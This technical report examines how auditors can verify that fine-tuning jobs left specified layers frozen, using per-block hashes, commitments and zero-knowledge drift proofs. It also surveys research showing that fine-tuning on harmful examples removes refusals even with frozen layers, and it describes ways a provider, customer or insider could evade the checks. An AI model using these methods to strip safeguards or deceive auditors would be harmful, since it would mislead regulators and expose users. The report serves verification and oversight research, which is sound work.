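# Verifying that fine-tuning jobs ran with specified parameters frozen

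## Fine-tuning jobs and what an auditor needs proved

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model. A company builds a general model over months. If a bank or hospital then wants that model to sort documents or answer in a certain style, a short training run on hundreds or thousands of examples is often enough. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer gets access to the changed model.

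The provider, which owns the base model and runs the fine-tuning jobs, can restrict what the training is able to change. For example, it might keep the lower layers of the network exactly as released, hoping to preserve the model's safety training. By default, an auditor or regulator has only the provider's word that the restriction was applied. The weights are a trade secret, the auditor does not control the data centre, and the customer often sees only the finished model's answers. To offer stronger evidence, the provider must first define exactly what it is claiming, which requires some terminology.

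### Weights, layers and frozen parameters

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it returns for a given text. They are arranged in layers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives from the layer below with its own weights and passes the result to the layer above.

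Training changes the weights in small steps. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a step as one pass, forward and backward, over a batch of training data. In the forward pass the model predicts the tokens in the batch, and the software computes the loss, a number for how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then works out a gradient for the weights: how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally a piece of software called the optimizer moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a proposal for auditing cloud fine-tuning, write this last operation for layer *l* at step *t* as

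θ(l, t+1), s(l, t+1) = Update( θ(l, t), s(l, t), ∇θ(l, t), η )

Here θ stands for the layer's weights, s for the optimizer's running record of earlier gradients, ∇θ for the gradient, and η for settings such as the learning rate, which scales each update.

Freezing a layer means skipping this operation for that layer. The layer still takes part in the forward pass, but after T steps θ(l, T) equals θ(l, 0) bit for bit. Setting the gradient to zero is not always enough, because AdamW, a widely used optimizer, normally shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. The training code therefore has to keep frozen weights out of the optimizer. Freezing is a choice made in the training code for one job, and nothing in the stored weights prevents someone from training them in the next job.

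Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Partial freezing updates some layers and freezes the rest. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes all the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If a layer's weights form a d × k matrix W, LoRA adds two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Training changes only A and B, which together have r(d + k) weights, compared with d × k in W. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, less than one percent of the roughly 16.8 million in W.

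Vendors' descriptions of LoRA can make it unclear which parameters are frozen. Microsoft, which uses LoRA in its service, describes the method as replacing the original matrix with a lower-rank approximation and tuning a subset of important parameters. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also describes LoRA as adjusting a subset of the parameters. Read literally, both descriptions mean that some base weights change, but standard LoRA changes none of them. A freezing policy that used this wording would be hard to audit because the auditor could not tell which parameters should have stayed the same.

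### What customers submit and what the provider decides

As of late 2026, OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft's service still covered several OpenAI models and a few open ones, according to its May 2026 documentation. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning for its own Gemini models, and AWS offers it for its Nova models and models from other companies.

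The customer's role is limited to picking a base model, uploading a file of example inputs and outputs, and optionally adjusting a few settings. The most common setting is the number of epochs, or full passes through the training file. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three settings, including adapter size, which Google Cloud's command-line reference limits to six values. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* gives a permitted range for every setting of every model.

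| Service | What the customer sets | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and other models at Microsoft | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier, random seed | Batch size at most 256 |
| Gemini at Google Cloud | Epochs, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier | Adapter size 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 |
| Nova Lite, Micro and Pro at AWS | Epochs, learning rate, warm-up steps | 1 to 5 epochs; 0 to 100 warm-up steps |
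| Llama 3.1 at AWS | Epochs, learning rate, batch size | 1 to 10 epochs; batch size fixed at 1 |

No setting in the table lets a customer choose which layers to train. The provider chooses them, along with the training code, the optimizer and the hardware. The provider can also choose the location. In Microsoft's cheaper "Global" tier, the company copies the data and weights to whichever region does the training. In its "Developer" tier, it can interrupt a job and resume it later.

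A closed model does not imply a frozen base either. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) describes both parameter-efficient and full-model training of Amazon's proprietary Nova models. Per-request pricing is available only for models tuned with the parameter-efficient method, which gives that method a commercial advantage.

Microsoft and Google Cloud both let customers continue training a model they have already tuned, so a job may not start from the provider's released model. An auditor therefore learns little from a claim that parameters are unchanged unless the provider specifies which model they are being compared with. What the customer receives also matters to an auditor, and it varies by model. A Gemini job returns the name of a tuned model and an address to send requests to. A job on an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B puts the weight files in the customer's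 own storage, and the customer can export them and run them elsewhere.

### The running example

This report uses one example throughout. A model has 8 billion parameters in 32 equal blocks. Each block is one layer with all its matrices and holds 250 million parameters. (This ignores the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers.) The provider's policy is to freeze the lower 24 blocks (6 billion parameters) and let the top 8 (2 billion) train. A customer's job trains on 100 million tokens, which is the number of tokens in the training file times the number of epochs. Google Cloud counts tokens the same way when it bills for its open-model jobs.

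The example is about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, for which Google Cloud lets the customer choose between full tuning and an adapter. None of the tuning options listed above includes the split of 24 and 8. A provider that wanted this split would write it into its own training code, which neither the customer nor the auditor can see.

### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is one sentence or all 8 billion parameters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to learn whether they hold the same file, without sending it. If the hashes differ, they can't tell from them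 whether one weight was altered or six billion were.

A commitment uses a published hash to show that data has not changed since a given date. If a provider publishes the hash of its base model on Monday and presents a set of weights on Friday, anyone with access to those weights can hash them and check that they match the model from Monday. Where someone could guess the data by trying likely candidates, the provider adds a secret random value before hashing. Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish a commitment to the base model before signing any fine-tuning contract, when it does not yet know which client it might want to cheat and so cannot doctor the model accordingly. A commitment does not rule out flaws that the weights already contained when the hash was published.

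A zero-knowledge proof goes further by establishing a statement about data that the checker never sees. In the running example, the provider might prove the statement "I hold two sets of weights that match these two published commitments, and their lower 24 blocks are identical." The auditor runs a short check on the proof. A false statement would pass with only negligible probability, and the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. The difficulty is the work of producing the proof, which grows with the amount of computation the statement covers. Jin and colleagues cite one system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra work to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a single token, and another that handles training but only for LoRA. Proving that two stored blocks are equal is a far smaller task than proving how a training run produced them, and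 a provider that says "we froze the lower blocks" could be offering either proof.

### One assertion, four claims

Suppose the provider in the example tells a regulator that its customers' fine-tuning leaves the lower 24 blocks unchanged. The regulator would need all of the following to be true before relying on this claim.

1. Unchanged weights: the 6 billion frozen parameters in the finished model equal those of the base model.
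2. Declared run: the job used the base model, data, settings and code that the provider declared, and the code froze the lower blocks at every step.
3. Completeness: the provider left no job and no machine out of what it declared.
4. Served model: the model that answers customers' requests is the one that the auditor checked.

If a declared-run claim is true and the declaration names the right base model, the frozen weights are unchanged. But unchanged weights don't prove that the job ran as declared. A provider could train all 32 blocks for most of the job and then copy the original lower 24 back in before saving the result. The saved file would pass any comparison with the base, although the top 8 blocks had learned for most of the run to work with altered lower blocks that the policy forbids. A regulator who cares only about the final weights may accept this, but it is unacceptable to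 one who relies on the declared data and settings, for example because the policy also bans certain training material.

Completeness and the served-model claim need evidence separate from both. Even perfect evidence about Tuesday's job doesn't show whether a second job, with every block trainable, ran on other machines the same night, or which weights the provider later loaded onto its servers. The served model can be the wrong one without any bad intent, since one job may yield several usable models. Microsoft, for example, saves a checkpoint (a working copy of the model) at the end of each epoch and keeps the three most recent available for deployment.

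In Jin and colleagues' formulation, the client verifies that the final weights came from the agreed training and that a given answer came from those verified weights. These tasks correspond to the declared-run and served-model claims. The formulation has no counterpart to completeness and doesn't need one, because a client who paid for one job has no stake in the others. A regulator has a stake in the other jobs too, and completeness is the hardest claim to support with evidence from any single job.

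### Who might cheat, and for what

The customer has the least power of any party but may have the most obvious motive, which is to get a model that no longer refuses certain requests or that has a skill the policy was meant to block. In a provider-run service, the customer cannot turn off the freezing but may be able to get around it. Google Cloud's open-model service lets customers start from their own checkpoint if its architecture matches a supported model. If a service combined this with a freezing policy, a customer could alter the lower blocks, upload the result and order an ordinary job. The training code would then freeze the altered weights. An auditor could detect this by comparing the frozen weights with the provider's released model, but not by comparing them with the job's starting checkpoint, which already contains the changes.

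A provider's gain from cheating depends on which claim it breaks. Jin and colleagues list ways a provider might save money, such as starting from a cheaper model, or training for one epoch on 50,000 samples when the client paid for three epochs on 100,000, which is a sixth of the work. Training for fewer epochs makes the declared run false but leaves the frozen blocks unchanged. Saving money is a poor reason to break a freeze, since Google Cloud describes full fine-tuning as the more expensive method. But the company also says full fine-tuning can potentially give higher quality on complex tasks, so a provider might be tempted to secretly train all 32 blocks for an important customer who found the restricted model disappointing. Once the tuned model is in service, the provider could save money by running a smaller model in its place, which would break the served-model claim.

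A provider can also make a false assertion without knowing it. A bug in the training code might leave a few of the lower blocks trainable, or one employee might act alone. Jin and colleagues describe a case where an insider secretly adds examples to the training set to plant a hidden behaviour, then removes them once the job is done. Good evidence would catch these problems too, so an honest provider has its own reason to want it.

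The cloud operator matters when the provider rents its machines. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) treats the software developer, the hosting company and the user as separate parties who may distrust one another, and notes that the host has privileged access to what runs on its chips. An operator could copy valuable weights, charge for computation it did not supply, or alter a job for a third party who pays or compels it to. The provider would then sign a false statement in good faith. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of the software that a machine loaded, exists largely to guard against the operator. Where one company is both provider and operator, as Google is with Gemini and AWS with Nova, there is no separate operator to steal from the provider, but the auditor also loses the only outside party whose records might contradict the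 provider's.

These parties can also act together. The scheme of Jin and colleagues treats the client as the defender, who chooses which pieces of the job to check only after it has run, so the provider cannot predict the choice. That works when the client fears getting less than it paid for. But if the client wanted the forbidden change and the provider agreed to make it, neither has any reason to check the pieces that would reveal it, so the auditor has to choose what to check.

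## Comparing the weights before and after the job

The easiest of the four claims to prove is that the frozen weights did not change. The auditor checks whether they are the same before and after the job, and one comparison can cover all 24 frozen blocks of the running example, so sampling is unnecessary. A single hash of the whole model can't show that these blocks stayed the same, because training the top 8 blocks is supposed to change the hash. The provider needs a commitment that lets the auditor compare the frozen blocks and ignore the rest.

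### Hashing block by block

The usual construction is a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. In the running example, the provider would build and use one as follows.

1. It hashes each of the base model's 32 blocks with SHA-256. At two bytes per weight a block takes up 500 MB, and its hash takes up 32 bytes. The 32 hashes are the leaves of the tree.
2. It joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 16 hashes. Repeating the step leaves 8, then 4, then 2, then a single hash called the root.
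3. It publishes the root before the job starts.
4. After the job it builds the same tree over the finished model and publishes the new root.

The two roots will differ because the top blocks changed. To show that block 5 did not, the provider gives the auditor the hash of block 5 and an inclusion proof for each tree. An inclusion proof contains the neighbouring hashes the auditor needs to compute the root from a leaf. A tree with 32 leaves has five levels above them, so each proof is five hashes, or 160 bytes. If the same leaf hash leads to both roots, block 5 is identical in the two models, unless the provider has found two different blocks with the same SHA-256 hash.

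Checking all 24 frozen blocks this way would take 48 inclusion proofs. If the leaves are in layer order, fewer hashes are enough, because one internal hash covers blocks 1 to 16, another covers blocks 17 to 24, and a third covers the trainable blocks 25 to 32. The provider sends the hashes for the two frozen groups, plus the old and new hashes for the trainable group. The auditor can recompute both roots from these four hashes, which total 128 bytes.

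The auditor never sees the weights. However, if the provider computed all the hashes itself, a match applies only to the two models it committed to. The provider could copy the old hashes into the second tree and deploy a different model. The comparison is stronger evidence when the auditor, or a machine the auditor trusts, hashes the finished weights directly.

Researchers have proposed hash trees for this kind of record. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a signed tree whose leaves include the initial weights and the details of the training procedure. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a tool that hashes models in GPU memory. It can produce one hash per layer, which they suggest for audit trails when fine-tuning modifies some layers and freezes the rest. Each GPU thread hashes a piece of 8,192 bytes, the tool combines these hashes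 into a tree for each layer, and the layer hashes form a tree for the model.

Hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If time scales with file size, the running example's 16 GB would take under a minute. On a GPU, Gan and Ghodsi measured speedups of up to 269 times when they hashed the model without regard to layers. Hashing layer by layer was usually slower, especially for models with many small layers, but it needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. They also got identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Hashing uses integers, so it avoids the rounding differences that training can have between GPUs, and an auditor can repeat it without the same type of GPU as the provider.

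### Why an honest model can fail

Hashes taken before and after the job will differ if any stored byte has changed, even if the job did not update any frozen weights.

The simplest cause is a change of number format. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural-network computations, hashes each tensor (a named block of numbers) together with its number type, shape and memory layout, and sorts the tensors by name. Saving 16-bit weights in a 32-bit file therefore changes every leaf, even though the values stay the same. Converting the file back to 16 bits fixes this. Training software also often adds prefixes to tensor names, which can cause problems too. Alphabetical sorting puts layer 10 ahead of layer 2, which would break up the groups in the shortcut above. A provider can avoid these problems by specifying in its policy exactly how to name, order and store the weights before hashing.

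Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, is harder to handle because it discards information. The auditor can't recover the original weights, but can quantise the base model in the same way and compare the results. This works only if the quantisation method is deterministic and does not depend on the customer's data or the trainable blocks. The comparison also proves slightly less, because rounding can hide small changes.

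Adapters can produce both false alarms and false reassurance. Training with an adapter leaves the base model frozen, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* confirms for one widely used open-source library. The stored base weights should therefore match in all 32 blocks, even if the adapter covers a block that was meant to stay frozen. But providers often merge the adapter for convenience, overwriting the base weights W with W + BA, where BA is the adapter's update. This changes the hash of any frozen block the adapter covers. Subtracting the adapter afterwards may not restore the original bits, because merging and subtracting both round. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* warns of small deviations when merging quantised weights. The auditor should compare the base weights before any merge.

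Comparing weights gives false reassurance when an adapter is kept separate from them. An adapter attached to block 5 changes what the block computes, but the block's stored weights still have the same hash. A policy that freezes the lower blocks should therefore say whether adapters may be attached to them. *TAO* has a second Merkle tree for the model's graph of operations, where an added adapter would show up.

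Some mismatches are real changes that the policy's author overlooked. Many language models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one table of numbers both to read input tokens and to score output tokens. In these models, training the output layer also changes the input embeddings, which come before all the frozen blocks. This is easy to do by accident. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a setting that fully trains chosen layers alongside an adapter, and uses the output layer as its example. The policy has to specify whether the shared table is frozen.

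Tied embeddings can also cause a false alarm. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, this common file format does not save shared tensors as such, partly because some frameworks do not support them. Instead, the saving function drops the duplicate and adds some metadata, so the list of tensors in the file can differ from the list in memory. An auditor also cannot assume that two tables described as tied are really one. NVIDIA's *tied weights*, part of the documentation for its training software, describes a function for ensuring that they share storage.

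Models may also contain buffers, which are stored numbers that the optimizer does not update. The standard example is batch normalisation, a technique common in image models and rare in language models, which keeps running averages of the data passing through a layer. *How to fix the result during inference at models using batchnorm*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, explains that these averages update during training unless the layer is in evaluation mode. Freezing the layer's weights does not stop these updates. The mode can also affect accuracy. In *Proper BatchNorm2d Mode during Fine-Tuning*, another discussion on the forum, a user reports at best 72 percent accuracy with the layer in training mode and 80 percent with it in evaluation mode.

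Finally, the commitment can cause a mismatch. If the provider adds a secret random value to each block before hashing and draws a fresh one after the job, identical blocks get different hashes. The provider can reuse the old value for each frozen block, which reveals only what it wants to prove, that the block is unchanged. If it uses fresh values, it needs a zero-knowledge proof that both hashes commit to the same block.

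The provider could detect most of these problems by running a job with zero training steps, saving the result and comparing its hashes with those of the original weights. Any mismatch would come from the software, since no training took place.

### Equality at the end or throughout the job

A provider that trains all 32 blocks and restores the lower 24 before saving will pass every comparison described so far. Whether this matters depends on the reason for the freeze.

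Whether the job freezes the lower blocks throughout or restores them at the end, the finished model is restricted to the same set of models, those with the original lower blocks and some setting of the top 8. So if the provider's reasoning holds for every setting of the top 8 blocks, it is enough that the lower blocks match the originals at the end. For example, the provider might want to store one copy of the lower blocks and share it among all its customers. Or it might have a monitoring tool that uses the output of block 24, which will be the same for a given text however the upper blocks were trained.

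Confirming that the lower blocks have their original weights after the job is not enough if the reasoning depends on how the top 8 blocks reached their final values. Suppose the provider ran fifty test jobs with the lower blocks frozen and found that the tuned models still refused dangerous requests. Those tests are evidence about what training usually produces under a freeze, but not about a job in which the upper blocks were trained with altered lower blocks, even if the provider later restored the originals.

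Microsoft's service keeps the last three checkpoints available for deployment, so an auditor of such a service would have to compare each of them with the base model, not only the final one. Comparing more checkpoints reduces the time available for unauthorised training but cannot eliminate it. If the running example's job made four passes through 25 million tokens, with a comparison after each pass, the provider could unfreeze the lower blocks just after one comparison and restore their original weights just before the next.

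Showing that the weights stayed fixed throughout therefore requires evidence about the computation. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the model owner publishes a task that names the trainable parameters and fixes all others at their starting values. A committee then re-runs randomly chosen stretches of the job. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training computation. Both methods require far more from the provider than comparing two files does.

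### Proofs that hide the weights

When the parameters must stay exactly the same, comparing plain hashes already keeps the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof is useful when the commitments contain fresh randomness, so that equal blocks have different hashes, or when the policy allows some changes and the auditor needs to know they stayed within the allowed limits.

These proofs can use a simple fact about random sums. Take the drift of one frozen block, meaning its weights after the job minus its weights before, and write it as a list of n numbers h₁, …, hₙ. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and every number except 0 has an inverse. Mathematicians call this a field of size p. Once the provider has committed to both models, the auditor picks n random numbers r₁, …, rₙ from the field, and the provider must prove that

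r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + … + rₙhₙ = 0

If the block is frozen, every h is 0 and the equation holds. If the job changed at least one weight, some hⱼ is not 0. Once all the random numbers except rⱼ are fixed, the other terms have a fixed sum c, and the equation holds only if rⱼ = −c / hⱼ. This is one of the p values that rⱼ could take, so the check misses the change with probability 1/p.

With p = 7, the auditor would miss one change in seven. With a 256-bit prime, the chance of a miss is around 1 in 10⁷⁷, whether the job altered one weight or all 250 million, and however small the changes. The provider must commit to the weights before the random numbers are drawn, because if it knew them in advance, it could choose changes that cancel out. In a proof without a live exchange, the software derives the random numbers by hashing the commitments, so the provider has no choice over them once it has committed.

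If the conversion from weights to field elements rounds, a small enough change becomes zero before the check begins. Treating each weight's 16 bits as a whole number avoids this, because different bit patterns always give different numbers.

### Three kinds of permitted change

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) builds a family of proofs around this idea. A trusted party releases a base model with a commitment, an untrusted fine-tuner commits to a changed model, and a verifier checks a proof that the difference between the two stays within a policy. In the running example, the provider both releases the base model and fine-tunes it, so the auditor cannot simply trust the base commitment and needs it to predate the job.

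The policy sets a limit for each block, of one of three kinds:

- A norm limit ε restricts the overall size of the drift, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The prover multiplies the changes by random signs, adds them up, and shows that the total is below a threshold. It repeats this m times.
- A rank limit r suits LoRA, because BA has rank at most r. The prover encodes the drift as a polynomial in two variables and commits to r products of one-variable polynomials that should add up to it. The verifier compares the two at a random point. For blocks of up to 4,096 × 4,096 and a 256-bit prime, a drift of higher rank passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.
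- A sparsity limit k restricts how many weights may change. The prover commits to a list that marks at most k positions and to the changes there. The random linear check then confirms that these account for the whole drift.

Freezing is the sparsity limit with k = 0, so no positions are marked and the claimed changes are all zero. Only the random linear check described above remains. In the running example, the provider would set k = 0 for the lower 24 blocks. The top 8 blocks may change freely, so they need no proof.

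Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on single blocks of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. They ran 500 attempts to break each kind of limit.

| Limit | Proof size | Time to prove | Violation attempted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at most ε | 67 KB | 19.2 s | Norm of 1.5ε | 498 of 500 |
| Rank at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 28.6 s | Rank 16 | 500 of 500 |
| At most 100 changes | 15 KB | 49.4 s | 500 changes | 500 of 500 |

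Verification took less than half a millisecond in each case. By comparison, Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, took about 11 hours to prove the norm limit for the same block, although its proof was only 192 bytes.

They also certified a complete model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning it with a rank-8 adapter. The proof was 1.7 MB and took 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. Because the prover handles each block separately, they expect a multi-core machine to bring the proving time under 30 seconds. GPT-2 was the largest complete model they tested, and the running example has about 65 times as many parameters.

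These timings don't show how long a finished system would take, because the prototype is written in Python and simulates the polynomial commitments. It commits to weights with SHA-256 Merkle trees, and a real proof would have to connect the random sums to those trees by proving the hash of every weight in the block. The paper assumes a sub-proof that does this. Even by the prototype's timings, the sparsity proof for the running example's 24 frozen blocks would take about five hours on one core, while plain hashing proves the same equality in under a minute.

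In the GPT-2 test, the layers without an adapter had drifted, with norms between 0.3 and 2.9. Standard LoRA does not change those layers, so either something trained them or the saving process altered them, and the paper does not explain which. The model passed because the policy allowed those layers a norm of up to 3.0, but it would have failed a policy that required them to stay frozen.

Rounding errors make the rank limit harder to check when an adapter has been merged into the weights. Adding BA to W and storing the result rounds each weight slightly, and these errors generally have full rank. Shang and colleagues report an effective rank of exactly 8, but they analyzed singular values, a method that can disregard tiny errors. A check over a finite field cannot disregard them, so an honest provider could fail it.

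Shang and colleagues also argue that such limits are unavoidable. They claim that if a policy allows arbitrary changes to a fixed share of a model's n weights, any non-interactive proof must grow in proportion to n. This claim covers only proofs that hold against a cheater with unlimited computing power. Groth16, which assumes a cheater with limited computing power, produces proofs of 192 bytes.

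The paper's argument for the claim doesn't work as given. In it, Alice holds one model, Bob holds the other, and Alice sends Bob a single message so that he can tell whether at most t weights differ or at least 3t. The argument depends on the message length having to be proportional to n. But when t is a fixed share of n, Alice can send the values at a few hundred random positions, and Bob can use them to estimate the share that differs. A lower bound may still hold for telling t changes from t + 1, but this argument does not establish it. In any case, the claim is irrelevant to freezing, where no changes are permitted.

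### The norm limit does not hold as stated

The norm limit has a more serious problem. Its threshold for each random sum is

τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The sums scatter around zero with a standard deviation equal to the norm of the drift, and the threshold is high so that honest models almost never fail. For δ = 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, τ is more than six times ε whatever the number of sums. With the 40 sums used in the benchmarks, it is 7.1ε.

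According to the paper's soundness theorem, however, an accepted drift has a norm of at most (1 + γ)ε, except with probability δ. For the same 40 sums and the same δ, its formula gives γ = 0.10, so a drift just over 10 percent above the limit should almost never be accepted.

A drift with norm 1.1ε would almost always pass the check. It fails only if at least one of 40 sums lies beyond 7.1ε, which is about 6.5 standard deviations. By the paper's bound on such sums, the chance of this is below one in ten million. Even a drift three times the permitted size would pass about half the time. The error is in the proof of the theorem, which uses a bound on the probability that a sum is large as a bound on the probability that it is small.

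The reported experiment does not fit the formula either. With δ = 0.005, the value the paper gives for its tests, the threshold is 4.4ε. A drift of 1.5ε spread evenly over the block should then be rejected in about 63 of 500 trials, but the paper reports 498 rejections. The prototype presumably used a different threshold. Averaging the squares of the sums would estimate the norm more directly. But with 40 sums, the estimate of the squared norm has a standard error of about 22 percent, and a 10 percent excess in the norm raises its square by only 21 percent, so a reliable check would need many more sums.

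The check for exact freezing does not depend on the norm check or its proof. It has no ε and no threshold, and the argument for its 1/p error uses only the fact that a non-zero number has an inverse. Setting ε to zero in the norm check would not produce the exact check, because the paper's formula for m, the number of sums, divides by ε² and would require infinitely many. If rounding causes a provider's frozen blocks not to match, allowing a small norm instead of fixing the file format would replace a sound check with one that currently lacks a valid proof. A drift with a small norm can also still have a large effect on what a model does.

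## What frozen weights guarantee about behaviour

If the provider in the running example proves that the lower 24 blocks are exactly as released, the regulator knows that 6 billion weights have kept their values. If the embeddings are frozen too and the lower blocks have no adapter, the regulator also knows that block 24 gives the same output for a given text as in the base model. The regulator doesn't know whether the tuned model still refuses to help with a crime, because the model's response depends on all 32 blocks and the job trained 8 of them.

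*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) acknowledges the same limit for the drift proofs described in the previous section and presents those proofs as a complement to behavioural testing.

### How training gets around frozen weights

A toy model shows how fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests even when its frozen blocks still detect them. The frozen blocks output a number s, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for any other. The trainable block computes a score a·s + b, and the model refuses if the score is above zero. With a = 5 and b = −2, a harmful request scores 3 and a harmless one scores −2. If training lowers a to 1, the harmful request scores −1 and the model answers it, although s is still correct. Real models spread such signals over thousands of numbers, but training can reduce their effect on the trainable blocks' output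 in the same way.

An adapter on a frozen layer can cancel part of that layer's output. If a policy freezes only the middle layers, training can still change the layers below them, which changes the frozen layers' inputs and therefore their outputs.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found evidence that models can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally after fine-tuning has made them rarely refuse. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They then fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each, with no layers frozen, and the tuned models refused at most 6 percent of harmful requests. The original probe still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75 and 99.5 percent of the time. Base models without any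 safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so this result doesn't show that the safety training survived.

### Early tests of freezing

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without changing its base weights. After adapter training that cost less than $200, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities on two others. A provider that ran this job and kept the adapter separate could still prove that it had frozen all 70 billion base weights.

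Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to find the weights that refusals depend on. In Llama 2 7B Chat, removing less than 3 percent of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from zero to over 90 percent. But freezing the important weights gave little protection. With 67 percent of all weights frozen, the model answered 89 of 100 harmful requests after training on 100 examples from a general instruction dataset, compared with 94 when nothing was frozen. Freezing helped more when they trained on only ten examples. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

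Freezing whole layers worked better in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024). In each of four models, the researchers froze five to nine neighbouring middle layers, where the model starts to process harmful and harmless prompts differently. They then trained on data that contained nothing harmful but made the model more compliant. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by 2.84 percentage points on average, compared with 58.03 points under full fine-tuning. Freezing other groups of layers did not protect the models. Performance on the customer's task hardly changed, although *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing limits how well a model can adapt.

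*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger effect from freezing the bottom layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. After fine-tuning on ten examples designed to change the model's identity, 99.8 percent of jailbreaks succeeded. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.61 percent, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.15 percent. However, ten examples is a very small attack, and the only size at which Wei and colleagues saw much benefit from freezing.

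### Attackers who know which layers are frozen

Lee and colleagues tested freezing against an attacker who knows which layers are frozen and trains the others on harmful examples. For each of six models, they first found the shallowest layer at which refusals returned when they replaced the tuned model's internal state with the original model's. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B, with 18 of its 32 layers frozen, refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests after the attack, compared with 92 to 96 percent before it. None of the other five models refused more than 3 percent after the attack.

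They also tested the split in the running example, freezing the lower 24 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the top 8. The model again refused at most 1 percent. With only the top four layers trainable, refusals were just as rare, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled 70 to 75 percent of the answers unsafe.

Lee and colleagues froze the layers that Li and colleagues had identified, using the same four models, and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. The models then refused between 0 and 19 percent of harmful requests, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results. The two papers' findings are compatible because they used different training data. Li and colleagues had already found that their defence weakened as they mixed more harmful examples into the training data.

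The table shows how strongly the benefit of freezing depends on the training data. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, as each paper measured it.

| Test | Frozen part | Training examples | Nothing frozen | With freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 67% of weights | 10 general | 53% | 23% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 67% of weights | 100 general | 94% | 89% |
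| Li and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 9 middle layers | 1,000 ordinary, 50 harmful | 26.0% | 7.9% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 9 middle layers | 1,000 ordinary, 200 harmful | 93.5% | 68.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Lower 18 layers | 95 ordinary, 5 harmful | 90–100% | 8–26% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Lower 18 layers | 85 ordinary, 15 harmful | 98–100% | 86–92% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Lower 18 layers | 100 harmful | 100% | 99–100% |

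Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data happens to be a few percent harmful, but doesn't protect against someone who chooses the percentage. A provider also can't use the table to set a safe percentage. Lee and colleagues' freeze mostly held with 5 percent harmful data, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks at that percentage succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time against SaLoRA, a type of adapter that also steers updates away from directions linked to safety. Attacks on an ordinary adapter succeeded 94 to 96 percent of the time.

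Results also differ between models. When Lee and colleagues left only the top layer trainable, OLMo 2 13B still refused at least 90 percent of harmful requests after the attack, and Llama Guard classified none of its answers as unsafe. Four of the other models refused 13 percent or less. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) likewise reports that an adapter on one layer was enough to undo the safeguards of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

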